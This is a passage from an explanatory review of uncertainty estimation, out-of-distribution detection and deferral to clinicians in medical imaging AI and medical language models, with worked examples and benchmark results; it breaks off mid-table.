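Here *f*(*x*) is the image's features, *μ*ₖ is their average over training images with diagnosis *k*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the average by 2 units on only the first feature has a distance of 2² / 4 = 1. An image that differs by 2 units on only the second has a distance of 2² / 0.25 = 16, because training images vary less on that feature.

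*Energy scores* use the logits:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 12 and 10. Energy also depends on the overall size of the logits, which tends to be larger for familiar images. It is −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second.

A *density model* learns how probable an image is, and the detector flags improbable images. Li and colleagues note that these models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

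*Reconstruction error* is the difference between an image and the copy made by an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained only on chest X-rays should rebuild a chest well and a hand badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image.

### Wrong body parts, new scanners and unseen diseases

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on three kinds of unfamiliar image. Some were unrelated to the task, such as a hand X-ray sent to a chest model. Others showed the right body part in the wrong way, such as a side view sent to a model for frontal views. The rest were properly taken images of diseases missing from the training data.

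Many detectors could identify the first two kinds of unfamiliar image among chest X-rays and retinal photographs. To test the third kind, images of diseases absent from training, the researchers trained chest models on ten findings and held back four others, including pneumothorax. No detector recognised the held-back diseases significantly better than chance across the repeated trials. The best detector overall was a simple classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar features. It needs examples of unfamiliar images, so developers have to guess which kinds a hospital will send.

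*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar tumour slides from three kinds of unfamiliar image, where 50% is chance.

| Detector | New scanners | Other tumours, mostly with other equipment too | Cell samples from other medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 53.4% | 55.9% | 80.9% |
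| Energy score | 54.5% | 56.9% | 84.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 58.6% | 63.2% | 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 99.2% | 91.8% | 100.0% |

The last detector looks nearly perfect, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It used examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights, and it relies partly on early layers, which respond to edges and colours. It therefore detects images from new equipment easily. Its performance fell sharply when the images showed a different cell type but came from the same scanner and institution. A hospital cannot assume that a detector that flags images from a new scanner will also flag images of a new disease.

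Confidence scores can fail to flag even images of the wrong body part. For a model that identified instruments in gallbladder surgery, softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 32.5% for detecting images of bowel polyps and eye surgery. The model was usually more confident on those images than on images of gallbladder surgery.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting wrong predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs as related problems and proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for both. However, a wrong prediction and an unfamiliar input can need very different referrals.

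Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the model's accuracy stays at 92%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all of the first 1,000 images from the new machine, and radiologists would read every one to catch 80 errors, while a perfect detector of errors would flag only those 80. For 1,000 images from the old machine, the detector of unfamiliar images would flag nothing, and all 80 errors would go unreviewed.

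Li and colleagues argue that better scores of the same kind cannot close this gap. A classifier's uncertainty score measures how unclear it is which of the known diagnoses fits best, so an ambiguous but familiar image can score higher than an image of something new. Gutbrod and colleagues found an example in the surgical video, where the model's average confidence when it labelled an instrument a "grasper" was 79% on familiar video and 94% on unfamiliar video of robotic kidney surgery in pigs.

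Feature distance has a related weakness, because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but which directions were useful depended on the unfamiliar images to be detected.

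A hospital can therefore use both checks, treating a run of unfamiliar images as a reason to test the model before relying on it and an uncertain prediction as a reason to have a clinician read that case.

### What changes between hospitals

Dataset shift between hospitals usually combines several changes, which have different effects on a deferral system.

| Change | Accuracy | Uncertainty scores | Deferrals at a fixed threshold |
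|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Often falls | Can rise or fall across all images | Can jump or drop at once |
| Patients | Can fall for groups that were rare in training | Rise only if the network picks up the difference | May not increase for the affected group |
| Disease frequency | Sensitivity and specificity may hold, but the chance that a given result is right changes | Stay the same for a given image, even though its chance of error has changed | Rise or fall with the mix of cases |
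| Labelling | Changes because the standard for a right answer has changed | Stay the same | Stay the same |

Scanner settings can affect a model's confidence even when the anatomy is the same. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting survival from CT scans, separated scans by settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current. Differences in these settings systematically shifted the model's output confidence.

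A change in disease frequency makes even well-calibrated probabilities wrong. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, and its frequency changes from *π* to *π*′, the correct odds are

new odds = old odds × [*π*′ / (1 − *π*′)] / [*π* / (1 − *π*)]

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), 62.5% of the training patients had chronic kidney disease, compared with 23.7% at the new site. The formula multiplies the odds by about 0.19, so a stated 90% risk should be 63% and a stated 20% risk should be 4%. Based on the stated risks, a system that defers whenever the chance of error is above 10% would wrongly keep the first case, where the real chance of error is 37%, and wrongly defer the second, where it is 4%.

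Correcting for frequency would not have fixed the kidney models, because the patients and their records had also changed. Seven of the 24 inputs were not routinely recorded at the new site, so the investigators filled them in with typical values from the training data, which carried no information about individual patients. The original test had also been too easy, with an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 patients. At the new site, the best model had an AUROC of only 0.579 and a calibration error of 0.68.

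Changes in labelling criteria are the hardest to notice from the model's output. Suppose a retinal model was trained to refer patients with moderate disease, but a new clinic refers only those with severe disease. Each confident referral of a moderate case counts as an error at the new clinic, even though the images, scores and deferral rate have not changed.

### When 20% becomes 55% or 8%

Suppose a model with two possible diagnoses defers every image whose uncertainty score is above 0.10. The score is above 0.10 when the two logits differ by less than 2.2, as they do for 20% of images at the home hospital. Hospital B's older machine produces images with less contrast, which shrinks every difference between the logits to two thirds of what it would have been at home. Hospital C's machine sharpens its images, which increases every difference by half.

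The table follows 1,000 similar patients at each hospital, grouped by the difference their images would have had at home.

| Difference at home | Patients | Home hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.47 | 80 | Deferred | Deferred | Deferred |
| 1.47 to 2.2 | 120 | Deferred | Deferred | Kept |
| 2.2 to 3.3 | 350 | Kept | Deferred | Kept |
| Above 3.3 | 450 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
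| Total deferred | | 200 (20%) | 550 (55%) | 80 (8%) |

The more probable diagnosis is the same at all three hospitals, so accuracy is unchanged. However, hospital B's radiologists have nearly three times the expected work. Hospital C's have less than half, but the software there diagnoses 120 images that it would have deferred at its home hospital. If its probabilities at the home hospital were accurate, about 17 of those diagnoses are wrong.

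Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, measured a jump of this kind. They trained ensembles of five networks to judge whether thyroid nodules were malignant. Their rule sent an image to a radiologist if the networks' disagreement exceeded a threshold meant to catch the top 20%, or if the probability of cancer was intermediate. The rule referred 31.1% of 5,000 images from the original collection and, with every setting unchanged, 63.0% of 614 images from another public collection.

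Part of the increase came from a change in the mix of cases. The rule had referred 59.5% of benign nodules in the home images but only 19.8% of malignant ones, and malignant nodules made up 71.5% of the home images and 38.4% of the new images. If the referral rate for each type had stayed the same, the new mix would have raised referrals to about 44%. The remaining 19 points must come from other differences, such as the equipment or the way the investigators cropped the images. This split is approximate because the home figures come from five ensembles and the figure for the new images comes from a sixth.

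The extra referrals did not make the remaining answers reliable. When the system recommended a biopsy, the nodule was malignant 95.1% of the time in the original setting and 62.4% of the time on the new images. The lower frequency of cancer in the new images would by itself have reduced that figure only to about 83%.

A model can also be confidently wrong on images from a new dataset. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained a small classifier on features from RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images. On 366 images from the original collection, the classifier missed three cases that needed referral, and deferring the most uncertain 20% of images caught all three. On 1,878 images from a second collection, it missed 616 of the 844 cases that needed referral. Deferring the most uncertain 20% still left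 519 misses, more than the roughly 493 expected from deferring 20% at random.

These tests moved models from one public dataset to another. They show how thresholds behave on new images, but they don't measure patient outcomes at hospitals that use the system.

### The glaucoma comparison of 2025

Wundram and Baumgartner tested whether uncertainty scores could replace learned deferral. They expected the scores to work better on unfamiliar images because the scores aren't trained to route cases from a particular hospital. They used 101,442 retinal photographs from AIROGS, a public glaucoma screening dataset in which about 3% of images show the disease, and kept 10% for testing.

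The study compared two learned deferral rules with five uncertainty methods. The one-stage rule was a single network with an extra "defer" output. The two-stage rule was a small network that received an ensemble's probabilities and entropies, then either chose a diagnosis or deferred. The uncertainty methods were softmax confidence, an ensemble, dropout, a Flipout network and *SWAG*, which uses the weights a network passes through during training to estimate a range of plausible weights, then draws several networks from that range.

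Neither learned rule used clinicians' decisions. Training penalized every deferral equally, as Chow's rule does. The study therefore compares uncertainty scores with trained abstention. A rule that also learns which cases doctors judge well might do better.

On familiar images, balanced accuracy on the remaining cases rose steadily as softmax confidence, SWAG and the Flipout network deferred more. The learned rules helped at first, but one began to do worse at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. Both were hard to control, since a slight change in the cost setting could greatly change the deferral rate, and the investigators had to train ten versions of each with different costs. The two-stage rule also learned a shortcut, deferring mostly images with glaucoma whether or not the model would have classified them correctly.

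Most uncertainty scores were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes caused the system to defer every image. The Flipout network's scores were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

Blurring the test images made little difference to most methods. With moderate random noise, only SWAG and the Flipout network still improved as they deferred more cases. The two-stage rule got worse at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images the model would have classified correctly.

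Blur and noise only approximate how images might differ at a new hospital. The more realistic test used Chákṣu, a collection that includes photographs from a camera not used in AIROGS.

| Method | AUC, familiar images | AUC, new camera | Glaucoma detected, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 0.532 | 4.2% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.810 | 0.411 | 4.2% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.583 | 70.8% |
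| Flipout network | 0.799 | 0.606 | 16.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 0.575 | 29.2% |
| One-stage learned rule | 0.836 | 0.567 | 58.3% |
| Two-stage learned rule | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0% |

Every model did so badly that the investigators saw no point in testing deferral. SWAG detected the most glaucoma, but it also misclassified nearly 79% of healthy eyes as diseased. The detection rates are all multiples of 1/24, so the set may have had as few as 24 images with glaucoma, too few to rank the methods. The study supports using uncertainty scores rather than these two trained rules on familiar or artificially degraded images, but it provides no evidence that either approach can make a failing model safe.

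### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Rejecting a poor image is safe only if someone can follow up with the patient. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's software for diabetic retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. Their study was one of the first of how such a system worked in patient care.

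Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had been sending photographs of patients' eyes to specialists elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's screening software could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes, but its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in Thai screening at 8% to 39%.

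Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet added to the delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

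Beede (2020) wrote in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study. The system had automatically referred all patients whose images it rejected, but eye specialists began reviewing those images alongside the patients' medical records instead. This kept the human check and spared some patients a journey.

A later study at nine Thai primary care sites, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, excluded patients if staff could not photograph either eye. Its results therefore leave out some of the people for whom image-based screening works least well.

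### Recalibrating, retuning and monitoring

Local recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities or uncertainty estimates to match outcomes at the new site. It restored the coverage of Mehrtens and colleagues' conformal sets at new clinics. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested recalibration on models that estimate blood pressure from a light-based pulse sensor. Recalibration substantially improved the uncertainty estimates from dropout, usually most on the datasets where the models had performed worst. Temperature scaling and conformal methods gave the most consistent gains.

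In the invented example, temperature scaling would fix the thresholds at hospitals B and C, because only the size of the logits had changed there. It cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly, such as Mardhani's transferred classifier, which had an AUC of 0.58 on the second collection. Lowering its threshold until it missed only 10 cases produced false alarms for 1,018 of the 1,034 healthy or mildly affected eyes.

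Retuning means keeping the model but choosing new thresholds using local cases. Shafie and colleagues took a breast screening model trained on one dataset, chose its threshold on part of the Canadian dataset and tested it on the rest. Their model dismissed cases more effectively than a baseline retuned the same way, although the two had almost the same AUROC (0.721 and 0.718). They did not test the original thresholds, so the results do not show how much retuning helped.

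Retuning also needs many local cases. Sadib and colleagues chose thresholds on 400 images at a time from the home collection. Across repetitions, the probability below which the system advised against a biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images sent for review from 22.9% to 39.3%. A small hospital that retuned on 400 images could see similar variation by chance.

When ranking fails, the remaining option is to train on local data. Mardhani trained another classifier on 8,765 images from the second collection, using the same RETFound features. It missed 129 cases, while the transferred classifier missed 616. After deferring the most uncertain 20%, they missed 72 and 519, respectively. The two classifiers were of different types, so local training may not explain the whole difference.

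Monitoring the deferral rate has the least direct evidence, but it is easy because it needs no diagnoses. The jump measured by Sadib and colleagues would have been obvious in a batch of 50 images, which should contain about 16 referrals, give or take 3, at the home rate and about 31 at the new rate. A smaller change takes longer to confirm. A hospital would need about 900 images to show, with a margin of three standard deviations, that a rise from 20% to 24% was not due to chance.

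An alarm on the deferral rate should respond to falls as well as rises, since hospital C's drop to 8% was the more dangerous change. Even then, the rate can stay steady when labelling changes, or when a rise in one group of patients cancels a fall in another. To catch these problems, clinicians would have to check a random sample of the software's answers on cases it did not defer.

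## Uncertainty maps for checking automated contours

The models described so far give one answer per image or per finding. *Segmentation* software instead labels every pixel of an image, or every *voxel* (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan, to outline an organ or tumour. In radiotherapy planning, these outlines, called *contours*, determine which tissue to irradiate and which to spare.

Clinicians check and correct automated contours before treatment. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (2026), outlining ten head and neck organs by hand took 21.2 minutes. The software took about 20 seconds, but checking and adjusting its contours brought the total to 9.25 minutes. Some radiotherapy centres redraw contours during treatment as the patient's anatomy changes. According to Chaves de Plaza (2022), checking these takes between several minutes and an hour.

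An *uncertainty map* colours each voxel by how uncertain the model is about it, so that clinicians can check the least certain parts first. Such maps are still a research tool. *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, notes that clinics do not currently show them to staff.

The usual measure of a contour's quality is the *Dice score*, which compares it with an expert's contour. If *A* is the set of voxels inside one contour and *B* the set inside the other, then

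Dice = 2 |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The Dice score is 1 for identical contours and 0 for contours that don't overlap. If the model and the expert each outline 100 voxels and share 90 of them, the score is 0.9.

### Why every border lights up

Software can build an uncertainty map with the same methods that measure uncertainty for whole images. At each voxel, it calculates the entropy of the predicted probabilities or the disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

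Suppose five networks outline a kidney, and their contours are never more than one voxel apart. At some border voxels, three networks assign a probability near 1 to kidney and two assign a probability near 0. The average probability is then about 0.6 and the entropy is about 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, although all five contours may be good enough for treatment. Deep inside the kidney and far outside it, the networks agree and the entropy is near zero. A map of the entropy therefore shows a bright line around the kidney.

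Experts also place borders differently, so the contours used for training are inconsistent at the borders. *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy* compared radiation oncologists' contours of organs and treatment targets for cervical cancer with an original contour from another institution. The average Dice score was 0.76, with scores above 0.90 for the kidneys, liver and bladder but below 0.60 for the stomach and spinal cord. When the oncologists started from automated contours, the average rose to 0.82 and the median time fell from 82 to 51 minutes. Diffuse brain tumours are even harder to outline because they have no sharp edge. According to *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features*, contours can vary substantially even when the same person repeats them.

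This variation makes it hard to define a failed contour. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which covers many structures on CT and MRI scans, counts a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure. By that standard, the oncologists' own contours of the stomach would typically fail.

### From a map to one decision

A hospital usually needs to make one decision for each contour: accept it or send it for correction. The simplest approach is to average the uncertainty over the whole image, but a large organ has a long border, so its average is high even when its contour is good.

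In one invented slice of 100 by 100 pixels, the model outlines a square organ 60 pixels wide but places it one pixel too far to the left. The 480 pixels next to the predicted border have probabilities of about 25% or 75%, which is 0.81 bits of entropy each. In a second invented slice of the same size, the model misses an organ 8 pixels wide, giving each of its 64 pixels a 5% probability, which is 0.29 bits of entropy. All other pixels in both slices have an entropy of zero.

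| Measure | Large organ, good contour | Small organ, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.98 | 0 |
| Average entropy of the slice | 0.039 bits | 0.0018 bits |
| Average entropy of the most uncertain 10-by-10 patch | 0.29 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Average entropy away from predicted borders | 0 bits | 0.0018 bits |

The average uncertainty over the slice is 21 times as high for the good contour as for the missed organ. Using only the most uncertain patch narrows the gap, but the good contour still scores as more uncertain. Ignoring pixels near predicted borders gives the missed organ the higher score, because the model drew no border there and the organ's pixels still count. However, this method would also ignore a serious error at the edge of a tumour.

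Another approach compares whole contours instead of using the map. If an ensemble's *M* members produce the contours *A*₁ to *A*ₘ, the *pairwise Dice score* is their average agreement:

pairwise Dice = 2 / (*M*(*M* − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ Dice(*A*ᵢ, *A*ⱼ)

Small shifts in the border of the large organ barely affect this score, which stays near 0.98 if the contours are about a pixel apart. Now suppose that only one of five networks finds the small organ, and that the software counts two empty contours as perfect agreement. Four of the ten pairs then score 0 and six score 1, so the average is 0.6 and the contour goes to a clinician. If all five networks miss the organ, the average is 1 and the software accepts the empty contour.

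Developers can also train a separate network to predict the Dice score from the image and the contour, which is called *quality regression*. *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) adds the uncertainty map as a third input. Such a network could learn that an organ should be present even when the whole ensemble misses it, but it needs training examples of both good and bad contours.

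Some missed organs can be detected without an uncertainty score. *IMPACT-Seg* measures entropy inside each predicted structure, so it can't score a structure the model never drew, and it counts those cases separately. Software can also flag an empty contour for any organ that every patient should have. This doesn't work for tumours, because the patient may not have one and the empty contour may be correct.

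### Benchmarks of failure detection

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared these approaches on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with COVID-19. Most test sets included a shift, such as scans from new hospitals or machines. They used risk-coverage curves, with one minus the Dice score as the error for each scan.

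An ensemble of five networks with the pairwise Dice score performed best overall, and dropout with the same score was a close second. Averaging a single network's entropy was clearly better than random ranking only for the heart and prostate. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the ensemble's AURC was more than 0.1 lower, so the Dice score of the accepted contours was more than 0.1 higher on average across all thresholds. Some of that gain came from better contours rather than better detection of bad ones.

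Quality regression often came third but did worse on the prostate and COVID-19 scans. The prostate set had only 26 training scans to learn from. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unfamiliar a scan is, came first on most datasets at recognising scans from a different source, but it was not among the best methods for finding failures.

The ensemble also had silent failures. On one kidney scan, its members agreed with each other but wrongly marked an additional kidney and masses outside the kidneys, so their pairwise Dice score did not flag the errors.

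*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) tested more ways of reducing a map to one score, on ten datasets that included tissue slides and lung nodules as well as street scenes and crops. The plain average ranked lowest for detecting failures. The best score averaged only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the model had assigned to the object. This limits the effect of empty background, but if the model misses an organ completely, the number of pixels is zero and the score is undefined. The comparison covered only scores calculated from uncertainty maps, so it doesn't show whether the best one would beat pairwise Dice.

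The best score also depended on the task. For recognising images from an unfamiliar source, the best methods included averages within each predicted class and a statistical model that combined several scores. The plain average performed about as well as random guessing in six of ten tests.

Some newer methods avoid training an ensemble. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) uses one trained network and replaces some of its internal image statistics with those from training scans. If the contour changes a lot, the scan goes to the top of the review list. A hospital can also compare contours from two separate products without access to either model's probabilities. In *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues detected errors from disagreement between two independently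 made contours, with an accuracy above 90% for most structures in the female pelvis.

Reviewing uncertain contours can still take a lot of work. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) rejected the most uncertain contours of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. This excluded about 26% of all contours when uncertainty was measured by variance or mutual information, and 35% when it was measured by entropy.

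### The QU-BraTS challenge

A clinician may want to correct part of a contour rather than reject all of it, which requires a good uncertainty map. The QU-BraTS challenge of 2020 scored such maps. In it, 14 teams outlined three overlapping tumour regions on brain scans from 166 patients and gave every voxel an uncertainty value from 0 to 100 (Mehta, Filos and colleagues, *QU-BraTS*, 2021).

The organisers removed the voxels above a series of uncertainty thresholds and recalculated the Dice score on the rest. A team could raise its Dice score by marking nearly everything as uncertain, so they also measured the share of correct tumour voxels and the share of correct healthy voxels that each threshold removed. They plotted all three against the threshold and combined the areas under the curves:

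score = [Dice area + (1 − lost tumour area) + (1 − lost healthy area)] / 3

Two of their examples show why the penalties matter. At a threshold of 25, the Dice score rose from 0.94 to 0.97 in one slice and from 0.92 to 0.975 in another. The second slice scored slightly higher, but only after losing 25% of its correct tumour voxels, compared with 10% in the first.

The table gives the ranks of five teams. Teams with no statistically significant difference share a rank.

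| Team | Segmentation | Uncertainty, full score | Uncertainty, Dice area only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| UmU | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| QTIM | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| nsu_btr | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 10 | 7 | 2 |

UmU and QTIM tied on segmentation but not on uncertainty, so good contours did not guarantee good uncertainty maps. Team Alpaca came second when ranked only by Dice area, because its maps marked all the healthy tissue as uncertain at low thresholds. A clinician who followed those maps would have had to review most of the brain.

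Team SCAN found that it could raise its full score by treating every voxel it had labelled as tumour as certain and marking uncertainty only in tissue it had labelled healthy. It won, but its maps could not flag healthy tissue wrongly outlined as tumour. In one patient, they marked no uncertainty where part of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles had been wrongly labelled as tumour. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the score. Each team also used its own segmentation model, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty method.

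### Rules for accepting or deferring pixels

A map or a ranking does not determine how much a clinician should review. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that quality scores do not specify how much of an image to show the reviewer or what fraction of the errors the reviewer would then not see.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tests rules for making that choice on photographs of the retina, in which a network outlined the blood vessels. It describes three possible actions (accept a pixel, flag it for a second look or defer it to a person), but the rules it tests only accept or defer. One rule defers every pixel above a fixed uncertainty. Another defers a fixed share of each image, here 25%. The last multiplies a pixel's uncertainty *u* by its closeness to a probability of 50%:

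*s* = *u* × (1 − 2 |*p* − 0.5|)

For two pixels with the same uncertainty of 0.05, a vessel probability of 52% gives a score of 0.048 and one of 92% gives 0.008, so the rule defers the borderline pixel first.

| Source of uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate among accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 30 runs | Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Dropout, 30 runs | Fixed share of each image | 25.0% | 42.4% |
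| Dropout, 30 runs | Weighted by closeness to 50% | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Test-time augmentation, 6 runs | Fixed threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Test-time augmentation, 6 runs | Fixed share of each image | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Test-time augmentation, 6 runs | Weighted by closeness to 50% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

The best combination reduced the error rate from 6.4% of all pixels to 1.3% of accepted pixels. But it deferred about 65,000 pixels per image, of which only about 22% were wrong. Vessels typically cover 10% to 15% of a retinal photograph, so a clinician would have to review an area larger than the vessels. The weighted rule made a large difference with dropout but very little with test-time augmentation.

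The results come from 20 test images and one network design, and no clinician reviewed the deferred pixels. Test-time augmentation detected wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, but its advantage over 30 runs of dropout is uncertain because the paper gives both 0.722 and 0.838 for dropout. On two other retinal collections, the AUROC stayed above 0.83. In a test of the fixed-share rule, the error rate fell by 45.6%, but by only 7.9% when the images had mild blur and noise. None of the rules can catch a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background.

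### Uncertain borders and false hearts

A bright area on an uncertainty map can mean a slightly misplaced border or a structure that should not be there. Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*. They used a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, to outline the heart and lungs on CT scans for breast radiotherapy. For each pixel, they built a conformal prediction set, which lists the structures the pixel might belong to, and they counted the pixel as uncertain if the set listed more than one structure.

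With a 90% coverage target, the uncertain pixels lay mostly along borders, and removing them barely changed the contours. The heart's *intersection over union*, an overlap measure related to the Dice score, fell from 0.874 to 0.861. But in 3,409 (28.7%) of the 11,860 slices with both lungs outlined, the model also drew a heart that was absent from the reference contours.

The investigators then raised the coverage target in small steps from 90% to 99.5%, which makes more pixels uncertain. A real structure lost pixels slowly, mainly at its edge, while a false one tended to shrink much faster. On average, the peak rate of change was more than 2.3 times as high for false structures. They set a cut-off that 90% of real structures would pass:

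| Structure | False structures caught | Real structures wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 136 of 237 | 94 of 944 |
| Left lung | 324 of 448 | 130 of 1,296 |
| Right lung | 249 of 373 | 129 of 1,290 |

For the heart, this would reduce the share of kept contours that are false from 20% to 11%. If the software deleted everything it flagged, it would also remove 94 correct heart contours, so sending the flagged contours to a clinician would be safer.

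Borden and colleagues have not validated the method in clinical practice, and the cut-offs need testing on independent data. Some of the "false" hearts may be real heart tissue that nobody had outlined, because the scans date from 2001 to 2019 and contouring practice changed during those years. Commercial products may not provide access to the probabilities the method requires. The coverage guarantee is weak protection against a missed organ because it is an average over pixels. In the invented slice with the missed organ, the model still labels 99.4% of the pixels correctly.

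### Corrections with and without a map

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected automated contours of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same contours again, this time with a coloured map showing the disagreement between ten networks.

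Three of the oncologists were faster with the map, with median times per patient falling by 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes (15%, 14% and 33%). The fourth estimated 7 minutes for both rounds instead of measuring the time. Since the round with the map always came second, practice may explain some of the saving.

The map mainly affected the areas marked as certain, where the oncologists changed half as many prostate voxels as before. The investigators had expected it to draw attention to uncertain areas. There was no clear pattern for the rectum. The oncologist whose ratings changed the most, towards lower confidence, was the only one who did not find the map helpful.

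Fewer edits are an improvement only if the avoided edits were unnecessary. The study did not measure how many errors the oncologists caught, so it can't rule out that they left real mistakes uncorrected. Rogowski and colleagues mention that automation bias may have influenced the results. For one patient, an oncologist changed the prostate contour substantially without the map (a Dice score of 0.91 with the original) and hardly at all with it (0.98). The automated contours were already very good, so there were few serious errors to find.

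In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, six clinicians edited ten patients' contours with and without simulated uncertainty maps. That experiment also started from high-quality contours and focused on editing time, the amount of editing and the clinicians' opinions.

Testing whether uncertainty maps help clinicians catch errors would require contours with known mistakes. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* used planted errors, but without uncertainty maps. One physicist who reviewed ten patients' plans caught half of the errors. After a software fault forced the investigators to restart with five plans, every physicist overlooked an error in which the CT scan lacked slices. An uncertainty map might not have revealed that error, since a model can assign low uncertainty to every slice it receives.

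## Medical language models that abstain or ask for help

Image classifiers and segmentation networks output a probability for each diagnosis or pixel. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so developers need other ways to measure its confidence in an answer. When confidence is low, the model can also use text to request a missing test result or explain the uncertainty to the clinician who takes over.

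### Four ways to measure confidence in a written answer

The first method uses *token probabilities*. The model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

*p*(answer) = Πₜ *p*(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

The probability a model assigns to an answer falls as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.36, so developers often average over the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities. The probability of a diagnosis can also be split among different wordings. If a model would write "pulmonary embolism" with a probability of 0.45, "a clot in the lung" with 0.35 and "pneumonia" with 0.20, the probability of its most likely diagnosis is 0.80, not 0.45. Tang and Chen make the general point that the probability of a piece of text is not directly the probability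 of the decision it expresses.

*Stated confidence* is simpler. The software shows the model its own answer and asks how certain it is.

A third method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers mean pulmonary embolism, two mean pneumonia and one means heart failure, the entropy is 1.16 bits. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree, even if they are wrong.

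The fourth method adds a *trained confidence head*, a small network that takes the language model's internal activations as input and learns from labelled cases which answers tend to be right. The better-calibrated of Tang and Chen's two models has such a head. Its calibration was better on three of four kinds of task but worse on counting blood cells.

| Method | Access needed | Typical runs per answer |
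|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities, which some commercial services withhold | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 2 |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | 10 or more |
| Trained confidence head | Internal activations, so usually a downloadable model | 1 |

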